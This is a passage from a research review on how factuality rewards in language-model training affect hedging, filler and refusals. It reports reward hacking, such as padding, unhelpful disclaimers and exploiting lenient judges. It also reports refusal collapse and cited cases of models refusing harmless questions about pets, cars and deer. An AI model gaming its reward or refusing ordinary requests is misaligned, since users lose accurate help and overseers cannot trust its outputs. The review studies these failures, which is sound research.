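In biographies, the untrained model wrote at least as much filler as any of the trained models. In answers to general requests, only FactGRPO wrote more, with filler making up 25% of its supported claims compared with 20% for the untrained model. The reward would be expected to increase filler, but this difference is small and depends on an imperfect relevance check. Two people reviewed a sample of claims, and where they agreed on relevance, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. The true amount of filler could therefore be much lower for every model.

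The model trained with FactGRPO also had little opportunity to exploit its reward in this test. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original amount, and the average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. The runs in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* were much longer, so they are better evidence of what the reward does over time. They showed a problem when the relevance term was missing or the detail bonus was large.

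Repeating a fact can also earn reward. In one FactAlign biography, VeriScore counted two nearly identical claims that a woman was a community leader and credited both. A factuality reward based on such counts would reward the same information twice unless duplicates were removed.

### Penalties on individual sentences

FactGRPO tests a method that judges parts of a response separately but does not assign credit to each part separately. FactAlign is a closer test of sentence-level penalties in ordinary prose, because part of its training applies only to the sentence the checker judged.

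FactAlign builds on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on examples labelled desirable or undesirable. Training makes the desirable text more likely and the undesirable text less likely, relative to the starting model. Huang and Chen used two labels:

- **For the whole answer:** desirable if its F1@100 score is above 0.75. This score combines precision with recall, and recall keeps rising until the answer reaches 100 claims.
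- **For each sentence:** desirable if evidence supports every claim in it. The model learns to make that sentence more or less likely given the text before it.

The training objective gives the sentence part twice the weight of the answer part, so training can make a false sentence less likely even when it appears in a good answer.

These labels create opposite pressures. The answer label encourages many claims, because an answer with 80% precision needs recall of about 71% to count as desirable. Under the sentence label, as under the minimum rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole sentence undesirable, which favours sentences with few claims. A true but generic sentence also counts as desirable.

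In the published results, models wrote more. The prompts asked for as many details as possible. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters went from 66.8 claims per answer to 135.1, and its precision rose from 77.4% to 79.6%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from 121.5 claims to 132.6, and its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%. The answer label rewards volume directly and probably caused most of the increase.

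Huang and Chen also trained the Gemma model for one round with and without the sentence labels. With the labels, precision was 78.4% and F1@100 was 77.1. Without them, precision was 73.3% and F1@100 was 73.1. Recall calculated from these averages is roughly 76% with the labels and 73% without, though the average F1 score isn't exactly the F1 of the averages. Still, if sentence penalties had made the model drop many claims, recall should have been clearly lower with the labels.

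The changes were similar but smaller in the rerun. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released Llama version of FactAlign on 190 prompts, it wrote 45.2 claims per answer, compared with 46.0 for its starting model. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. In their common test, the FactAlign model wrote slightly less filler than the starting model on both kinds of long answer.

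The evidence on repetition is mixed. Huang and Chen reported that models often became repetitive when they trained only on factuality data, without general examples of good answers. Amatya and colleagues also left out the general examples when they retrained the Gemma model, but the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Answers also shrank from 705 words to 593, while claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Accuracy did not improve, because unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

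FactAlign provides no evidence that sentence-level penalties increase filler, at least when a separate label rewards recall. Neither study counted hedges, so the model might still have softened its claims.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also used local credit, but on a model's reasoning rather than its finished prose. An automatic checker gave each sentence of reasoning +1 if the evidence supported it, −1 if the evidence contradicted it and 0 otherwise. GRPO first calculated one advantage for the whole response. Li and Ng then reversed its sign for contradicted sentences in good responses and for supported sentences in bad ones.

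This arrangement gives neutral sentences less credit than Wu's factuality reward gives to any sentence that passes. Training makes a neutral sentence more likely only if the whole response scored above average, but it makes a supported sentence more likely either way. The response's score also includes the average of the sentence scores, so adding a neutral sentence lowers the response's score whenever that average is positive. The model could still earn credit for true but useless sentences if the evidence supports them.

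Responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO training, but more of their content was factual. The full method, which applies each score to its own sentence, was more accurate on mathematics and on a test of recognizing false answers than a version that merged the same scores into one reward. Applying scores this way also improved accuracy in CorVer, but here it did so without making responses longer.

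### When declining pays more than answering

A refusal is the surest way to avoid a false claim. Whether it raises the reward depends on what the developer pays for it. Suppose a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and a refusal earns r. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays more when:

p > (b + r)/(a + b)

KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only if p is greater than two-thirds. If a refusal earned 0, the threshold would be one-third. If a refusal earned −1, as a wrong answer does, any guess with some chance of being right would score better on average than refusing.

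The complete reward has two other parts. A response gains or loses 1 point for its format, and it earns up to 1 more for the share of facts in its reasoning that have support. Ren and colleagues trained two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. For one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the share of wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered only five questions (1.7%) correctly in both cases, so the drop in wrong answers came from about 60 more refusals.

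Most of those refusals were probably warranted for this model. Its chance of answering a typical SimpleQA question correctly was far below two-thirds, so the reward would have favoured declining far more often than the model did. Accuracy measures can easily mislead, though, as accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.1% to 2.8% with no additional correct answers.

Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with parts of the reward removed. The table gives the share of questions each version declined on SimpleQA and on a similar set of questions in Chinese.

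| Reward | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Format and supported reasoning | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Format and final answer | 37.3% | 55.0% |
| All three | 40.7% | 35.0% |
| All three, but a refusal loses 1 point | 20.3% | 8.7% |

In this experiment, the increase in refusals came from the reward for the final answer, not from checking individual facts in the reasoning. Adding the fact checks to the format reward lowered refusals slightly. Adding them to the final-answer reward lowered refusals on the Chinese questions and raised them a little on SimpleQA.

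When training deducted a point for each refusal, the model refused more often at first and then began to guess. The researchers attribute the early rise in refusals to the penalty for wrong answers. But a refusal lost as much as a wrong answer, so something else in the training must have contributed. The later shift to guessing is expected under equal penalties, because a guess might be right.

Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme result in the KnowRL model that its developers released. It declined to answer 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for its starting model. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but measured accuracy rose from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35) because the measure left out refusals.

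They also retrained a model with the method several times. In four runs, the model was declining 97% to 100% of questions by the last fifth of training, while its responses shrank from 344 tokens to 89. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the rate in the paper. The other two used the paper's settings but skipped the supervised training that should come first. With both the supervised training and the lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

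The reward for declining was the same in every run, so the two-thirds threshold can't explain the difference by itself. The model's initial refusal rate may be part of the explanation. Supervised training had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a test of 300 questions, and GRPO can reinforce a refusal only if one appears among the sampled answers. At the lower learning rate, refusals may not have become common before training ended.

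Supervised training also explains a change in the opposite direction, toward fewer refusals. In the common test, the untrained model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions. It declined 42% after supervised training, before it had received any reward, and 41% after training with FactGRPO's reward, which gives nothing for a refusal.

### Answers too short to be wrong

A model that must answer can still limit its risk by saying very little. Averaging scores across claims should encourage this, since it favours keeping only the safest claims. FLAME ranks answers by precision, so it is a good place to check whether answers get shorter.

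In a small preliminary experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write biographies. After supervised training on its own answers, it wrote an average of 13.4 correct facts and 21.8 wrong ones per biography. The researchers then sampled more of its answers, ranked them by precision and trained the model to prefer the more accurate ones. The averages changed to 15.4 correct and 20.7 wrong, so the model became slightly more accurate without stating fewer facts.

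Taking the preferred answers from a model that could look up information did much more harm. The trained model wrote 12.7 correct facts and 34.9 wrong ones. The preferred answers were more accurate, but they contained facts that the trained model didn't know. Lin and colleagues concluded that this training encourages a model to state unfamiliar information. This is the opposite of strategic hedging, since the model makes firm claims without grounds for them.

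To keep answers useful, the full version of FLAME also discards a pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instructions, and it applies the factuality ranking only to requests that need factual answers. The final models still tended to give less detail on unfamiliar subjects, or to decline to answer. In the common test, the FLAME model wrote about 15% fewer claims per biography than the untrained model and declined slightly more SimpleQA questions (85% against 81%). It answered 32 of 1,000 correctly, compared with 34, so its higher accuracy on attempted questions came from attempting fewer questions.

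How much this reduces helpfulness is uncertain. Lin and colleagues reported that a judge preferred FLAME's answers to those from standard training 51.2% of the time. Amatya and colleagues retrained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, and got 37.7%. The original reward models and judge were unavailable, so they used substitutes, which may account for some of the gap.

FAITH produced much shorter answers. In the common test, it averaged 0.6 claims per biography, including 0.4 supported claims. Its precision was 37.4%, higher than the untrained model's 35.1%, because a biography of one word or phrase contains little that could be wrong. After the relevance check removed off-topic claims from both, the gap widened, with FAITH at 37.2% and the untrained model at 28.3%. When the score also included recall, FAITH scored below 0.04 and the untrained model scored 0.37.

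On the general factual requests, a scoring convention reversed the result. Most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claims, and the researchers scored the precision of those answers as zero, which gave an average precision of 10.1%. Excluding them raised the average to 78.1%.

The biographies probably became so short because of the first stage of FAITH's training, in which the model imitates short reference answers to quiz questions, rather than because of the factuality reward. They averaged 274 words before FAITH's training, three after the first stage, and still three after the reinforcement learning that followed. The reward may have helped to keep them short, since it accepts a partial answer if the reference contains it, so "York" could pass for "New York".

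Dong and colleagues designed FAITH for questions with short answers, often just a few words, and wanted the model to decline when it lacked the knowledge. Their method samples six answers to each training question, then sorts the question into one of four knowledge states based on how many answers are correct and how much they vary in meaning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a second amount of +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state.

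As the formula is written, the second amount depends only on the question, so every answer to that question receives it. It therefore can't make declining score higher than guessing, and a guess that might be right always has the higher expected reward. In the rerun of FAITH's own tests, the model almost never declined, although the method classified 17% to 56% of the questions in each set as ones the model couldn't answer. On the 1,000 SimpleQA questions in the common test, the trained model got 49 right and 951 wrong. The untrained model got 34 right and about 154 wrong, and declined the rest.

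## Padding and vagueness when whole answers are scored

Models also pad their answers when training gives each answer a single score. If ordinary preference training already produces filler and needless caveats, finding them after sentence-level training doesn't show that the sentence penalties caused them. Research on whole-answer rewards supports ordinary preference training as an explanation for padding and vagueness, but much less so for hedging.

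### Length as a substitute for quality

People often choose the longer of two answers, and reward models learn that preference, so a model can earn more reward by writing more, whether or not the extra text helps. Singhal and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this by replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone. According to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), training on that reward reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had added to supervised training.

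Automatic evaluation also favored longer answers. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by having a language model compare their answers with those of a reference model. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which estimates how the comparisons would have turned out if the answers had been equally long. This raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

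The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still lists exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It also cites work that found a strong length bias in process reward models, so the bias isn't unique to whole-answer scoring.

Not all newer reward models favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer (171 words) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one, with and without padding. If length made no difference, padding would not change the result.

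The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the right answer was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer ones did worse when the right answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Whole-answer rewards therefore no longer reliably encourage padding, and any comparison with sentence-level rewards will depend partly on which reward model scores the whole answers.

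### How GRPO lengthens wrong answers

The training algorithm can make answers longer even when the reward doesn't depend on length. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer. With an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets −0.01, while each token in a 400-token answer gets −0.0025. Adding text to a wrong answer therefore weakens the penalty on every token. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

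Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. As quoted in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), they found that the original algorithm "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)". *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, the average length of wrong answers to school mathematics problems rose from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. These figures come from only 100 problems. Training may also have changed which problems the model got wrong, and harder problems tend to need longer answers.

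The bias matters here because many factuality experiments use GRPO. An answer with several false claims usually scores below average, so filler can weaken the penalty on those claims even if the reward gives no credit for filler.

### Reward models and vague answers

Long answers aren't always vague, so length and vagueness need separate tests. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models respond to five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness.

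The researchers wanted pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to reduce it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original answer might also have measured the effect of other changes that GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites text.

To test vagueness, the researchers used questions about language-processing research, where a good answer needs detail. The vague version mentioned many aspects of the subject without explaining them, while the specific version covered one in depth at about the same length. In the paper's example, a question about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

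For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Paid online workers judged four of the features. The vagueness pairs required expert knowledge, so three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing, judged those.

The four reward models differed from the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. They also chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Three commercial language models, used as judges, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

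Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may be harder to prove false, so the training data penalizes them less. They did not test this conjecture. If it is right, scoring whole answers can encourage vagueness in the same way as a factual penalty on each sentence, because specific claims are more likely to be penalized in both cases.

Another possible explanation is that the reward model has learned to associate breadth with quality. GPT-4o was told to make the vague version cover a wider range of topics and sound comprehensive, so such a reward model would favour it even if nobody had ever penalized a false claim. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove training pairs in which a specific answer lost because of a factual error, retrain the reward model, and check whether it still favours vagueness.

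The preference for vagueness is also fairly easy to reduce. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added 1,000 training pairs in which a vague answer lost, the reward model's disagreement with people over vagueness fell by almost 23 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. This suggests that much of the preference comes from gaps in the training data rather than from giving the whole answer one score. The study did not train a chatbot on any of these reward models, so it shows an incentive to be vague but not how strongly a chatbot would respond to it.

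### Checklists that reward mentioning things

Some developers write a checklist, or *rubric*, for each question. A language model judges whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such checklists to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions.

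Among nearly 13,000 checklist items, those that reward the answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Three leading language models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the checklist, but the original model on 78.4% without it. The table gives their average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7.

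| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Checklist scores rose most for safety disclaimers. The model met 25.6% of those items before training and 60.4% afterwards, but its safety rating fell slightly. This is good evidence that a whole-answer reward can teach a model to add caveats that don't improve its answers.

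For a given question, answers that met more of the items about content tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims, but not a larger share of incorrect claims. Rewarding precision alone would therefore have done little to discourage the extra length.

Judging errors also rewarded vagueness. Mahmoud and colleagues examined more than 53,000 cases in which the training judge marked an item as met but three stronger judges all rejected it. In about a fifth of them, the training judge had accepted a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. Judging errors were much more common with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, than with a better one. In medical training, the share of newly credited items that the stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with the better judge.

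The researchers call the link between the checklists and the padding correlational, since they did not train a model on a more balanced checklist. They found the same pattern, but weaker, on HealthBench, a medical test whose checklists give 22.5% of the weight to errors and things to avoid. This doesn't show that rebalancing the checklists would help, because the model never trained on HealthBench's. Another limitation is that all the judges were language models, but such judges have more often been biased towards long answers, and these rated the longer ones worse.

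Unlike a penalty for false sentences, these checklists of things to include penalize missing content, but they don't penalize most errors. A model can add disclaimers under either method without lowering its score.

### Extra meanings, refusals and repetition

The extra clauses in *CoRe*'s search queries also came from a single reward for each query. That reward mainly compared how well the query matched videos people had clicked with how well it matched videos they had ignored, and the clicked videos tended to fit more of a search's possible meanings. The model was hedging between interpretations rather than about whether a claim was true, but it learned to do so without any sentence-level penalty.

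The researchers noticed the problem when queries grew longer and reached the 30-token limit more often, even as the reward improved. They added a small length penalty, which took away less than 3% of the reward even for queries that reached the limit. In a test on one week of data, the penalty cut the share of queries that reached the limit from 82% to 38%, and relevance scores rose slightly. The extra clauses had probably been adding very little reward, but training had still made them common.

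*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of excessive caution and length from models trained with PPO and an ordinary reward model. One user asked about chinchillas as pets, another asked whether cars from Japan or South Korea are more valuable than other imports, and a third asked how to put out food for wild deer. The model refused all three on ethical grounds, then repeatedly advised the users to seek help and support. In another example, a model explained what soil suits a cactus, wished the user good luck, and then began to explain how to move a succulent outside.

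A version trained with the same type of reward model and a KL penalty answered the questions about chinchillas, cars and deer normally, which fits the earlier calculation of how much the KL weight matters. But Miao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common the failures were. The reward also didn't cause all the repetition, since the model had already given almost the same description of chinchillas twice in one answer before reinforcement learning.

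Rewards for length can also encourage repetition. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for keeping its word count within a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 for a 3,000-word essay. They also penalized repeated content because a model can reach that range by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

### Pressure against expressing doubt

Whole-answer rewards often discourage hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined human preference data of the kind used to train reward models and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

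Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in all five of their reward models. They presented the same answer in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the answer was wrong, the reward models tended to score the blunt version higher, although the doubt was justified. Adding the hedge to right answers reduced the reward models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%.

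A reward model can favour vague answers and still penalize doubt, because a vague answer such as "Exercise supports health" can sound confident. A specific answer can also sound doubtful, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1964." Preference training could therefore push a model towards broad, confident statements instead of hedged ones. The evidence for this is indirect, since Fein and colleagues tested a conspicuous expression of doubt at the start of a short answer, not a "may" or "possibly" within a longer text.

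Grading answers only as right or wrong also discourages models from expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that this kind of grading rewards guessing, since a guess might be right and "I don't know" scores zero. Most of the popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

A factual penalty changes this calculation, because a false claim then lowers the score more than saying nothing, and a hedge may avoid the penalty. So if a model hedges more after training with such a penalty, ordinary preference training is less likely to be the cause than it would be if the model padded more.

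A bias in the reward model doesn't always carry over to the chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using one of the five reward models from the test of expressed doubt. Without a length penalty, the Llama model's accuracy and expressed confidence stayed close to their starting levels.

The researchers then subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, where it had to write its own answers. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. The model may have become overconfident because expressing doubt takes up tokens. At 4 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.4 points. A length penalty meant to remove filler may therefore also remove warranted hedges.

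### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether sentence-level scoring causes more hedging or filler than whole-answer scoring, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same questions. They would also need to test local judging and local credit separately, since changing both at once can't show which one affected the writing.

A test of local credit should use the same judge, evidence, sentence scores and KL weight for both versions, and the training algorithm should treat answer length the same way in both. The sentence rewards should add up to the whole-answer reward, apart from a constant for each question, so that both versions rank complete answers in the same order. Otherwise, one version might pad more because its reward gives more credit for length.

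Local judging is harder to test because a judge that reads one sentence at a time can't detect missing content. Both versions would need the same extra check for coverage, and their instructions would have to treat hedges and omissions the same way.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the problem to another feature of the text. They recommend measuring the answers models write after training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside accuracy. A study of sentence penalties should also count hedges, caveats and filler before and after training. It should repeat each training run several times, because chance differences between runs could be larger than a small effect on wording.

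Several existing studies meet some of these conditions.

| Study | Comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CorVer | The same sentence scores, averaged or applied separately | Questions had short answers |
| Li and Ng | The same sentence scores, merged or applied separately | Scored reasoning, not finished prose |
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | One final reward or equivalent sentence rewards | Different KL weights and very short texts |
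| FactAlign | Whole-answer labels, with or without sentence labels | Sentence labels added new information |
| Wu and colleagues, question answering | One preference reward or three separate rewards | Rewards learned from different annotations |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Whole-answer or claim-level judging | Judges had different instructions |

In the question-answering experiment, irrelevant clauses became more common only with the single preference reward, but none of the six studies reported how often models hedged under both kinds of scoring. CorVer comes closest to a fair test of local credit. Repeating its comparison on questions that need several paragraphs to answer, and counting hedges and filler, would test the hypothesis much more directly.

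## Hedging and filler in the prose of tuned models

If penalties for individual faults have made everyday chatbots evasive, those chatbots should hedge and pad more than the same models did before tuning. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a *tuned model*, often labelled "Instruct", by training it on example answers and then on people's preferences or other rewards. Several groups have compared base models, tuned models and people on the same writing tasks, and their findings on whether tuning increases hedging depend largely on which words they count.

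### Continuing the same text

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. The texts included academic papers, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. The researchers compared each continuation with the original author's next 500 words, using only the 8,290 texts for which every model produced a usable result. The models were two Llama 3 base models, their tuned versions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which have no public base versions.

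The table gives each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate.

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 tokens | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "almost" and "something like" | 1.3 | 92% | 67% | 63% | 50% |
| "Can", "may", "might" and "could" | 5.7 | 99% | 116% | 104% | 144% |
| "Seem" and "appear" | 0.7 | 105% | 128% | 179% | 131% |
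| Amplifiers such as "absolutely" | 2.1 | 85% | 45% | 46% | 63% |

Tuned models fall well below both people and base models in the first row, the study's own "hedges" category, but above both in the next two. The first three rows total about 7.7 words or phrases per 1,000 tokens for people, 7.6 for the base Llama and 8.4 for the tuned one. Tuning raised the total by about a tenth, although some of the increase may not be hedging, since "can" often describes an ability. The smaller Llama changed in the same directions.

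The phrases in the first row are mostly conversational. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models write in a dense, noun-heavy style even when asked to continue informal speech, which may be why those phrases became rarer. Amplifiers also fell by about half in the tuned Llama, so the model used less emphasis as well as fewer casual hedges.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, compared base and tuned versions of six model families on scientific writing. They split each of 42,000 medical abstracts from 2012 to 2021 in half, had each model write a second half, and looked at a 50-token stretch of each result. The share of stretches containing "could" was on average 6.1 percentage points higher for the tuned models than for the human originals.

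A second measure estimates how much of the excess came from tuning. It takes the tuned model's excess over people or over the base model, whichever is smaller, then subtracts any excess the base model already had over people. If a word appears in 10% of human stretches, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the tuned model's, the smaller excess is 8 points, the base model's excess over people is 2, and the score is 6. "Could" scored 5.3 points, so most of its overuse appeared after the base stage. "Potential" also rose after tuning.

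The overuse of "suggest", by contrast, was present before tuning. Base models used the word in a share of stretches 9.6 points higher than people did, and tuned models were 9.3 points higher than people. Base models also overused "may", by 3 points. Comparing only tuned models with people would have made tuning look like the cause of the overuse of "suggest".

### One round of preference training

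Comparing models that differ in a single training stage gives better evidence of cause. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a comparison for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A language model's ratings determined which answer in each pair was preferred.

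Across three tests of hallucination, the number of hedges rose from 1,874 to 4,263. "Appears to be" and its variants roughly doubled, from 798 to 1,681, while "possibly" rose only from 481 to 593. The share of answers with at least one hedge also rose on all three tests. The hedge counts aren't adjusted for answer length, so longer answers could explain part of the increase. Some of the new hedges may have been warranted, since a small model often misreads images.

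Preference training more than doubled hedging in this case, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned the style that its judge rated higher. DPO ordinarily compares complete answers, so this result weakens the case for treating extra hedging as a sign of sentence-level penalties. It also contrasts with the low scores that reward models gave to "I'm not entirely sure", which had suggested that ordinary preference training discourages expressions of doubt.

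Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) listed words that a tuned Llama model used more than its base version. "Nuanced", for instance, went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the listed words and the other with few. They recruited 400 people to rate them, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding nearly half the participants for inattention or haste, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the listed words.

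Under the standard reward-model formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1. With a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6. A preference too small for a rater to notice could therefore visibly change the model's wording. The experiment doesn't explain every word on the list. When the wordier version included "nuanced", raters preferred it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The most overused words were not hedges, so this is evidence about how preferences affect wording in general.

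### ChatGPT and student essays

Research on essays gives the strongest evidence that a tuned model hedges less than people. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that ChatGPT 4.0 wrote on the same subjects, including fox hunting, boxing and the national lottery. They searched for established markers of a writer's stance and checked every match by hand, excluding cases such as "may" used for permission.

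ChatGPT hedged less often than the students, 7.46 times per 1,000 words against 21.25. It also used fewer *boosters*, words that strengthen a claim (3.05 per 1,000 words against 9.88). Its essays were no bolder than theirs by the ratio of hedges to boosters, which was about 2.4 for ChatGPT and 2.2 for the students. ChatGPT also almost never wrote "I" or "my".

The prompt probably influenced the result. In their example prompt, Jiang and Hyland told ChatGPT it was an expert in academic writing and asked for 16 persuasive essays on transport. The students were also an unusual comparison group, because they used far more stance markers than published research articles do, perhaps from inexperience. But ChatGPT used fewer markers than even the articles did, so the students' habits can't fully explain the gap.

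Jiang and Hyland's *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025) also found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays. Shalevska's *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing* instead noted heavy use of some hedges, such as "may", in 100 essays by the older ChatGPT 3.5. Both findings can be true, since a model can use one hedge often and still use fewer hedges in total. None of the three studies included a base model, so they show how ChatGPT differed from people but not whether tuning caused the difference.

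Other comparisons with people are weaker or less direct. In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), human facilitators used slightly more hedging and empathetic language than a Llama model, but the difference no longer met the researchers' threshold when they compared turns of similar length. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models hedge little because they favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

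*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after ChatGPT appeared, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. The researchers think writing tools are removing the hedges. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found a similar decline in three sets of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, but an increase in abstracts from medRxiv, a medical preprint site. Nobody knows which of these abstracts a model helped to write, and people may also have changed their own style, so the trends are weak evidence about any particular training method.

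### Judging whether text is filler

Filler is harder to count than hedges because no list of words identifies it. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI text. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven repetition, five low information density and five wordiness. All four overlap with filler, though "slop" also covers problems such as factual errors and bias.

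Three professional editors then marked faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. Their agreement was 0.55 on low density and 0.24 on irrelevance, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of editors on whether a text was slop overall was only 0.07 to 0.21. They agreed more on where the problems were, and 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. The texts included human and AI writing, and the editors found faults in both.

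Capable reasoning models also failed to identify slop reliably, and the automatic relevance check that Amatya and colleagues used had similar trouble. A change of a few percentage points in measured filler could therefore come from the judge rather than the model's writing.

Models may also write more when they are unsure. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) noted that people often do this, and tested whether models do too by comparing the uncertainty of their long and short answers. It also proposed having a weak model answer first and a stronger one take over if the answer is too long. If uncertainty does lead to longer answers, harder questions will draw more filler whatever the reward, so comparisons between models need questions of similar difficulty.

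### The decline of medical disclaimers

Explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional, or is not qualified to give medical advice, were once common in models' medical answers but have almost disappeared. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted these statements in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, after sending 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025.

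| Release year | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
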